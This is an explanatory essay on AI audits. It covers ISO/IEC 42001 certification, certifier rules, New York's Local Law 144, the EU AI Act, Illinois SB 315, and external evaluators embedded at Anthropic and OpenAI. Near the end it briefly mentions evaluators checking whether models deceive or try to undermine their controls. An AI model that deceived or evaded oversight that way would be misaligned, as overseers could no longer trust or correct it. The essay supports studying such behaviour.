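At the 40% share, for example, the calculation is

0.517 × 0.6 / (0.517 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.4) ≈ 0.62

The proper audits are equally good in both cases, but when 40% of certificates are unearned, a certificate raises the bank's confidence in a supplier only from 60% to 62%. Once the unearned share passes about 43%, a certified supplier is more likely to be weak than an uncertified one, as happened with the TRUSTe seals.

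Much of the damage depends on which suppliers get the unearned certificates. If these went to suppliers at random, 60% of their holders would be sound, and the bank could still be 78% confident that a certified supplier was sound when 40% of certificates were unearned. Nobody knows the real share of unearned certificates for any ISO standard, or how many of their holders are sound, so the bank can't use these figures to assess an actual supplier.

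The bank would do better to find out which certifiers issue the unearned certificates. Ignoring those certifiers would return its confidence in the remaining certificates to 90%. If it can't tell the certifiers apart, it can be only 62% confident in Oxbow, even though Oxbow was properly audited, and Oxbow's directors may reasonably question whether to pay for a thorough audit next time.

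## Certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Researchers followed factories certified to ISO 14001 for years, but the AI standard is too new for similar studies, so it isn't known whether certified companies build or use AI better than others. For now, the best guide to what a certificate means is the rules that companies and their certifiers have to follow.

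### What the standard requires

Suppose Oxbow starts selling a hiring tool alongside its payroll software. Employers upload the applications for a vacancy, and the tool scores the applicants and proposes a shortlist. The tool runs on a language model that Oxbow rents from a large AI developer. One employer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it signs a contract.

Oxbow would find much of the standard familiar. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, as in ISO/IEC 27001, and include a defined scope, internal audits and reviews by the directors. The directors also adopt an AI policy, which sets out the firm's aims for AI and commits it to meeting applicable requirements. The AI risk assessment works like the one for information security, but covers what could go wrong with the tool.

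The main addition is the impact assessment. Oxbow has to assess how the tool could affect individuals, groups and society, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The people most affected are the applicants, who aren't Oxbow's customers and may not know that software scored them.

Annex A lists 38 controls. According to Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, an audit firm's sales page, they range from policies and data to the AI system life cycle and third-party relationships. Oxbow compares its own controls with this list and records the result in a Statement of Applicability, as it did for ISO/IEC 27001. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, Google Cloud tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". This is true of the annex, but a client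 still needs a reason, based on its own risks, for each control it omits.

The standard also doesn't specify how good the tool's results have to be. One control requires Oxbow to define and document how it tests the tool and what counts as a pass, but Oxbow chooses the pass mark.

### What an auditor would see

At stage 1, the auditor reads Oxbow's inventory of AI systems and its impact assessment. At stage 2, the evidence might include the name of the manager responsible for the hiring tool, notes on where the test data came from, the approval for the latest release, and a log of complaints from applicants. Linford & Company says stage 2 can take place in virtual meetings.

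The auditor would also see a test report. Say Oxbow has decided that the tool passes if it shortlists women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, a threshold borrowed from a rule of thumb in American employment law. It ran the tool on old applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the tool shortlisted 60 of the men and 50 of the women. The ratio is

(50 / 200) / (60 / 200) ≈ 0.83

so the tool passed. The auditor can confirm that Oxbow set the limit beforehand, ran the test and had the right person approve the release. But with so few applications, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.61 to 1.15. The tool could be well below Oxbow's own limit, or it could slightly favour women.

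The standard requires measurement methods that give valid results, so a good auditor would ask why Oxbow thought 400 applications were enough. But the standard doesn't set a sample size, and an auditor who knows little statistics might accept the 0.83.

The auditor could also complete an honest audit without establishing whether shortlisted applicants do the job better than rejected ones, whether the tool gives the same score when an applicant rewords a sentence, or whether it marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. If Oxbow's impact assessment identified one of these as a serious risk, the auditor should ask what Oxbow did about it. That may lead Oxbow to run a test, but the auditor doesn't have to run its own.

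The trade press and certifiers describe this limit accurately. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026), about a maker of face and fingerprint readers, explains that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. Linford & Company likewise tells clients that certification doesn't endorse any AI system, model or vendor.

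Certificate holders tend to link the certificate more closely to their products. The employment company G-P announced in *G-P Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that its certificate reinforced its commitment to "responsible AI-driven global hiring solutions". A job applicant who reads this could easily think the certificate means that somebody tested G-P's hiring software for fairness.

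### The case for the standard

A company can't manage AI systems it has never listed, and the standard requires it to list them. While making the list, Oxbow's directors might discover that the support team pastes customers' payroll queries into a public chatbot, and that the expenses app came with a fraud score that nobody at Oxbow understands. They would learn this before the audit, so it would be useful even if the audit were poor.

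The standard also requires the company to decide who is responsible. When an applicant complains about a rejection, the employer may blame Oxbow, and Oxbow may blame the developer of the language model. If Oxbow is certified, it should have a named person who receives the complaint and has the authority to withdraw the tool. KPMG (2025) lists defining responsibilities first among the benefits of an AI management system, ahead of assessing risks and monitoring systems throughout their lives. KPMG's page promotes the standard, but this benefit follows from what the standard requires.

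The standard gives buyers a common minimum. Without one, each employer would send Oxbow its own questionnaire about AI, and small employers wouldn't know what to ask. The standard is especially useful for the many companies that use AI without building it. Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025. However, the minimum covers only procedure. Two certified sellers of hiring tools may both have an impact assessment and a pass mark, but one may accept a ratio of 0.6 while the other requires 0.9.

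John Baird's company, Revio, advises others on AI risk and has itself obtained the certificate. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Baird said the biggest lesson was that governing AI is less about restricting it than about being able to explain it. Baird has a commercial interest, because Revio can now use the certificate to sell its advice, but many small firms would probably say the same after writing down for the first time what their AI systems do.

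### The rules for certifiers

In July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certification bodies. Several of the added requirements deal with failures well known from certification to older standards.

The ban on consultancy is broader. ISO (2025) forbids certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. If a certifier's staff act as a company's external data protection officer, for example, the certifier can't certify that company. It also can't carry out a client's internal audit under another name, such as an "inspection" or "assessment", or sell a client a preliminary review and then use it to shorten the certification audit.

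Certifiers also may not outsource this work to another organisation, though they may hire individual freelance auditors. Under such a rule, RINA couldn't have certified the Ali Enterprises factory based on a partner firm's audit, and Certech couldn't have left its Korean certificates to a subcontractor.

Each auditor needs:

- an education equivalent to university level;
- at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year working with AI;
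- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten audit days or three complete audits.

The team must also know the relevant AI law and understand the techniques the client uses, though no single member needs all the technical knowledge. Whoever reviews the audit report must meet the same criteria as the auditors. These requirements should keep out an ISO 9001 auditor who has only read about AI, and an accreditation body can check most of them from written records. However, one year of experience with AI systems and 24 hours of training, or three working days, are not much preparation for auditing a company that trains its own models.

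A team leader should have gained experience under someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so ISO allows three ISO/IEC 27001 audits to count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. The exception is reasonable because somebody has to lead the first audits, but it means that a client certified in December 2026 may have had a team leader whose previous audits were all about information security.

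Clients must tell the certifier before the audit if they can't share some evidence, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that evidence. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This is a good rule for an industry with many trade secrets, but a certifier that insists on access may lose the client to one that doesn't. The rule therefore depends on accreditation bodies reviewing how certifiers make these decisions.

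ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex on audit time, and whoever sets the time for an audit must know the standard and the law on AI. These requirements should limit how far certifiers can compete by offering fewer days. Audit time is hard to set for AI because headcount, the usual starting point for other standards, is a poor guide to the risk. For example, three people at Oxbow could run a tool that scores a million applicants a year. Linford & Company considers the number of AI systems, their risks, and the client's role and sites when it quotes a price.

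Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This covers damage from breaches of the certifier's own obligations, not from faults in the client's product. An injured applicant or employer would still have to show that the certifier was at fault, which took the women with PIP implants many years.

The certificate must cite the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and state that it doesn't authorise the client to label products. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a software company, cites version 1.2, dated 4 June 2025. Customers need that version to see which controls the company applied, because the certificate alone doesn't show them.

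Oxbow still chooses and pays its certifier, so it can go to whichever accredited one seems easiest. A certifier without accreditation can ignore ISO/IEC 42006.

### How many certificates and certifiers there are

The ISO Survey 2025 was the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. When Global ACI announced the survey in October 2026, it gave totals for the three largest standards but not for this one. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, claimed the same month that fewer than 400 organisations worldwide held the certificate, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026). The figure isn't reliable, because the company gave no source and had an interest in making the number look small. The survey's own count leaves out unaccredited certificates and those issued in 2026.

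More companies are preparing for certification than have obtained it. In research published in autumn 2025 by BSI, a large British certifier, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard (BSI, 2025). Taking such steps can mean as little as reading the standard, and BSI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the certification.

Accreditation began unevenly. BSI announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and that it was also accredited by RvA, the Dutch body. Lagonsin reported that JASANZ, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four certifiers by September 2026. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of ANAB's own among the documents certifiers must meet. With so few accredited certifiers, some clients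 will have little choice. This may reduce shopping for an easy audit, but it may also lead clients in a hurry to use an unaccredited certifier.

### What the developers' certificates cover

The best-known holders are large AI developers and cloud companies. By their own descriptions, their certificates cover quite different things.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certification in November 2024, covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; a service that extracts text from documents; and one that transcribes speech. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers customers to the certificate for the current list of services. Google's certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, which ordinary consumers use.

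Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. The certificate is for Microsoft's management system, so a customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft can't take it as evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

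Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating the risks of its AI systems, and made the certificate available on its website. It lists the standard in a help article about its commercial products, and directs users of its consumer products to another page. It is unclear from the article alone whether the certification covers the consumer products, so a customer would need to check the scope on the certificate.

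It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated in July, has columns for ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 but none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't list it either. But StackPosture, a website that tracks suppliers' certificates, marked OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certification as verified in June 2026. OpenAI's own pages are the better source but could be incomplete, so a customer who needs to know should ask OpenAI for the certificate.

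If Oxbow rents its language model through one of these certified services, the certificate doesn't cover its hiring tool. AWS tells customers that they are still responsible for defining their own scope, implementing controls and demonstrating conformity. Oxbow would be wrong to tell employers that its tool is "built on ISO 42001 certified AI" and let them draw conclusions about its shortlists from that.

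Some certifiers warn readers not to infer too much from a certificate. EY CertifyPoint's *Google GDC ISO 22301 certificate* (2025), which covers business continuity, not AI, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because certifiers examine only samples. Customers would benefit if press releases about AI certificates prominently included the same disclaimer.

### Early warning signs

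Nobody seems to have documented a certificate mill for ISO/IEC 42001 comparable to those for ISO 9001. There are some signs of where problems might start, but most also have an innocent explanation.

Certifiers issued prominent certificates before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for issuing them. AWS announced its certification eight months before the standard came out, Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's seven months before, and Anthropic's came six months before. All three companies described their certificates as accredited. Anthropic and AWS both name Schellman, which ANAB accredits, as their certifier. Schellman's auditors may have been as competent as ISO later required, but no international standard existed for checking their competence. ANAB's current requirements should close that gap as these clients go through later audits.

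AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. AWS is a large company with long experience of audits, so there may have been nothing wrong in the part of the system that the auditor examined. But a superficial audit would also have produced no findings, and customers can't tell which explanation is right without the report.

Unaccredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification is already on the market. BSI, which gains if buyers insist on accreditation, wrote that the rush to advertise AI audits raised questions of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Linford & Company markets ISO/IEC 42001 certification but states clearly that it isn't yet accredited for the standard and that any certificates it issues under the scheme are unaccredited. However, the firm holds ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001, and an employer who finds its name in ANAB's directory could assume that the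 accreditation covers AI as well.

E Com Security Solutions' listing on AWS Marketplace offers the firm's own "Certificate of Compliance" to clients whose systems are "aligned" with ISO/IEC 42001. The firm records the certificate on a blockchain so that others can verify it. This record can show that nobody altered the certificate after the firm issued it, but not how carefully anyone examined the client.

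APMG International, which sells training, says in *¿Qué es ISO 42001?* that people can become certified in three days. This certification is for individuals, not companies, and three days is a normal length for a course. However, if a consultant claims to be "ISO 42001 certified", customers may think the consultant's firm passed an audit.

Links between advisers and certifiers need more care, because a certifier that helps to build a client's framework breaks the rules. Cedars Digital, a Singapore company, announced that it had partnered with Deloitte and its certifier, SGS, "to build a robust AI governance framework" (Philippine Times, *Cedars Digital Achieves ISO/ IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). The rest of the announcement describes a proper division of work, with Deloitte advising and SGS issuing the certificate. The wording is therefore probably careless marketing, but it suggests that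 the company saw no harm in presenting its auditor as a partner.

Compliance platforms now include ISO 42001 among the frameworks they support. Delve, which faces unproven allegations over SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work, does so in its AWS Marketplace listing, though the listing shows only what Delve offers. Templates are a particular risk for impact assessments, because a few paragraphs about bias, privacy and transparency sound right for almost any AI system. An auditor could test Oxbow's impact assessment by asking an engineer which group of applicants the tool served worst in the last test, and what Oxbow changed as a result.

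Some customers may also stop checking suppliers that are certified. Aventra Group said its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass" months-long supplier reviews. An employer that did so would skip the one stage at which it could ask how the hiring tool treats applicants for its own jobs.

### Why AI is harder to audit, and where it is easier

Oxbow's hiring tool can change without any action by Oxbow, because the developer can replace the language model it uses. If the developer does this every three months, the model will change four times between yearly audits, and Oxbow's test of 400 applications may have been run on a model no longer in use. A sound management system would have Oxbow repeat the test after every change, and the auditor could ask for all four reports. This works only if the developer announces its changes or lets Oxbow stay on a fixed version. Quality and security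 systems change too, but a supplier rarely replaces a factory's production line overnight.

People also disagree about what a good result is. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 30 of the women meet its requirements. A tool that made no mistakes would shortlist exactly those people, but it would fail Oxbow's limit of 0.8 because the ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's would be 0.75. To pass, it would have to add two women who don't meet the requirements or drop three men who do. The requirements themselves may be unfair to women, but no test of the tool can settle that. Oxbow's auditor has only the measure that Oxbow chose, whereas an environmental auditor can compare a reading with a legal limit.

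Testing the tool's behaviour is much easier than testing a factory's. Oxbow could take 10,000 applications and submit each twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, changing nothing else. A language model may score the same application differently on two attempts, so some decisions will change by chance, but those changes should favour men and women about equally. Suppose the decision differs in 300 pairs and favours the man in 190 of them. If the name made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. At one cent per application, the test would cost $200.

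A human recruiter would notice the test after a few pairs, and Gujarat's back-checks required engineers to travel to each plant. A second tester can repeat a software test the same afternoon, get nearly the same answer, and run it again whenever the model changes. This removes one of the main obstacles to checking auditors in management system certification, which is that two honest people can look at the same office and disagree.

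The test detects only the kinds of bias it was designed to detect, so a tool that ignores names may still mark down applicants with career breaks. The tester also needs access to the version that employers use, since Oxbow could supply a less biased one for testing. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may ask Oxbow to run such a test during the audit and observe the results, but Oxbow can get its certificate without one.

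## AI audits required by law or agreed with developers

Oxbow can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without testing its hiring tool for bias, but New York City forbids some employers to use such a tool until an independent auditor has checked it for bias. The EU and Illinois have also passed laws that require outside audits of some AI products or developers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators access to their internal systems, although no law required it. Several of these audits examine the AI itself more closely than a management system audit does, but in most cases the audited company still chooses its auditor.

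### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing its selection rate by that of the category with the highest rate. Oxbow calculated its ratio of 0.83 the same way, from its shortlisting rates for women and men. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants might sue for discrimination under other laws.

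An auditor has less room for leniency in this arithmetic than in grading a nonconformity, but the result depends on which data are used. The city's rules let employers that use the same tool rely on one audit of their pooled data. Suppose the tool shortlists 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men at one employer, a ratio of 0.5, and 40 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men at another. Across both employers, it shortlists 60 of 200 women and 70 of 200 men, so both can publish a ratio of 0.86. A woman applying to the first employer couldn't tell from that ratio that it shortlists men at twice the rate of women.

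The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor. The auditor needs no licence, but the rules bar anyone who helped build the tool or has a financial interest in either company.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

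The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply only if the tool replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other criterion, so an employer whose recruiters look at the scores and then make their own decisions may conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but some employers may also have seen worse results and then decided that the law didn't apply to them.

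The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). None of the 17 is a proven violation, but the gap is too large for differences of opinion to explain.

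The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that publishes a poor audit therefore runs more risk than one that publishes none. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a long violation that is detected could become expensive. The law fines employers but has no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

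### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. If Oxbow sold its tool in Europe, Article 17 would require Oxbow to have a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing data and risks, monitoring the tool after sale and reporting serious incidents. Oxbow would also have to state which managers and staff are responsible for each task.

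However, no outside auditor would have to check any of this. For hiring tools, the Act relies on what it calls internal control, meaning that Oxbow reviews its own quality system and technical documents and signs a declaration that the tool conforms. A notified body, the kind of private assessor that failed to catch the PIP implants, is needed mainly in two cases:

- The system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, sorts them into sensitive categories, or infers their emotions. Even then, the provider may choose internal control if it fully applies European standards that cover all the requirements.
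- The AI is part of a product, such as a lift, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment.

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority does the notified body's work.

Where a notified body is needed, it has much stronger powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. It can examine the data used to train and test the system, and it can run its own tests if the provider's evidence doesn't satisfy it. If everything else proves insufficient, it can demand access to the trained model. Certificates last at most four years for systems on the Act's own high-risk list and at most five for AI in regulated products. The notified body carries out periodic audits while a certificate is valid. The Act doesn't require any of these to be unannounced, although the EU made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices after PIP.

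The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore still has an incentive to be lenient. But the penalties for leniency are heavier than in ordinary certification. A national authority designates each notified body and can suspend or withdraw its designation, and the European Commission can investigate its competence. A notified body that breaks its obligations also faces fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, may not sell consultancy that would compromise its independence, and must carry liability insurance.

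It will take some time to see how well this works. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, including hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity with Article 17. Such a presumption would require authorities to assume that the company complies unless they can show otherwise. Only a harmonised standard can give that presumption, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and the Commission has to publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

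CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, are writing a separate standard for Article 17, the draft prEN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to manage AI in line with objectives it sets itself, whereas prEN 18286 starts from what the Act requires of each product, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Oxbow could reuse much of its existing system, such as its internal audits and assignment of responsibilities, but would have to add the legal requirements. Even with a harmonised standard, a company gains the presumption of conformity by following the standard, not by holding a certificate, so a certifier that sells "AI Act certification" for hiring tools would be selling something the Act doesn't require.

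### Illinois SB 315

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires them to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must cover how the developer protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models and how it makes sure staff follow the framework.

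Illinois law requires each large developer, from 1 January 2028, to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). A developer that qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The law also sets detailed requirements for auditor competence and conflict-of-interest checks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Both also go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

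Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. It improves on the California and New York laws, which require published frameworks but no audit. If a developer promises in its framework to test each model before its own staff use it, an auditor can check when the tests took place and when the staff got access.

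But the developer writes the framework, just as Oxbow chose its own pass mark for bias. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that solves more than 60% of a set of hacking problems, and its next model solves 70%. If the developer raises the limit to 80% before release and publishes the change with a justification, as the law requires for material changes, the auditor may find that it complied with its framework. Outsiders could at least read the justification and object.

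The developer retains the auditor and presumably pays. No agency appears to license auditors in advance, so the state's most obvious remedy for a careless audit is action against the developer. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the largest first penalty would be 0.2% of that revenue, so a critical report may worry it more than the fine. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly gives private parties no right to sue.

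### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, began working inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, with access that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as employee-like. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the material and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

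Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know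 that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

There is some reason to trust it. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A client of an ISO certifier would hardly expect its auditor to publish such a disagreement.

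A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it can be independent, though a single example doesn't settle the matter. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisor.

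OpenAI has loosened its terms over the past year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's earlier contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep the contract terms confidential. OpenAI offered to pay its testers and said that payment never depended on the results. As with an ISO certifier's fee, this means that testers aren't paid more for a favorable result, but they may still favor the company in the hope of being invited back.

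In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's terms are the easiest to examine because the nonprofit research lab published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks on site to study how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

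Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found serious deception in such a model, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test to meet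 a deadline, Apollo would need the test records or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. The rule protects OpenAI from a misunderstood remark, but conversations with staff are also how an auditor discovers that a written procedure isn't in use. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because it will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. A certifier that both audited and consulted in this way would break ISO/IEC 17021-1.

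Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and says it and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

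The table compares these arrangements, with Transluce standing for OpenAI's pilot.

| | Local Law 144 | EU notified body | Illinois SB 315 | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Employer or vendor | Provider | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Who pays? | Employer or vendor | Provider | Presumably the developer | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
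| Who licenses the auditor? | Nobody | National authority | Apparently nobody, but the law sets conditions | Nobody | Nobody |
| What may the auditor see? | Not fixed by the rules | Documents, data and, as a last resort, the model | What it needs to check the framework | Employee-like access | Selected models, tests and records |
| What is published? | Selection rates and ratios | Usually the certificate's details, not the audit report | Summary and redacted report | Report with redactions | Report with redactions, nothing on internal-only models |
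| Who can punish a bad audit? | Nobody under this law | National authority | Attorney General, by acting against the developer | No public authority | No public authority |

### Four levels of assurance

A report may be called an audit whether the evaluator spent six weeks with a few models or could look almost anywhere in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence a report deserves. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the paper partly describes a market that their employers would serve.

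At level 1, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all developers of highly capable models. At level 2, auditors get more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

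Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors would take less for granted at each of these levels, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company being audited. PIP's auditors worked from records that PIP had prepared, which would have put them at the bottom of such a scale.

The levels would be most useful if an audit report stated its level prominently, because a company is unlikely to advertise that its auditor mostly took its word. The levels wouldn't stop an auditor from claiming level 2 after doing level 1 work. Somebody would have to check for this, and the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States.

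Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, an employer can rely on an audit for a year, even if the model behind the tool changes in the second month.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

The EU's arrangement is the only one in the table that requires a public authority to approve the auditor first. American lawmakers could likewise require an evaluator to get a licence before auditing an AI developer.

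Supporters of licensing can point to the market for ISO certificates, where anyone may set up as a certifier and buyers struggle to tell real certifiers from certificate mills. Licensing also raises L, an evaluator's loss from getting caught, because an evaluator that went easy on one developer could lose its work for all the others if a regulator found out. Brundage and colleagues favour an accreditation programme for auditors, run by the evaluation field itself, and want the body that audits the auditors to be able to revoke accreditation.

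The case against licensing is that few organisations can do this work and their methods change every few months. A regulator would probably ask for things it can check on paper, such as years of experience and written procedures, and a large accounting firm can supply these more easily than a small group that has just invented a better test. A government could also use licences to silence an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it or a company it favoured. Brundage and colleagues take the first concern seriously, and want the number of auditors to grow quickly and an oversight body that can innovate as fast as the private sector.

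Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different kinds of work. Nobody should need a licence to test a released model and publish the results, because requiring one would suppress useful criticism. An audit that a law relies on is different, because the public can't see the evidence and the developer is legally required to obtain a report. If Illinois lets each developer decide which auditor is competent, a developer that wants an easy audit will look for an auditor willing to provide one. Anthropic and its competitors would all choose their own auditors under such a rule, so their views on licensing deserve the same caution as a certifier's views on accreditation.

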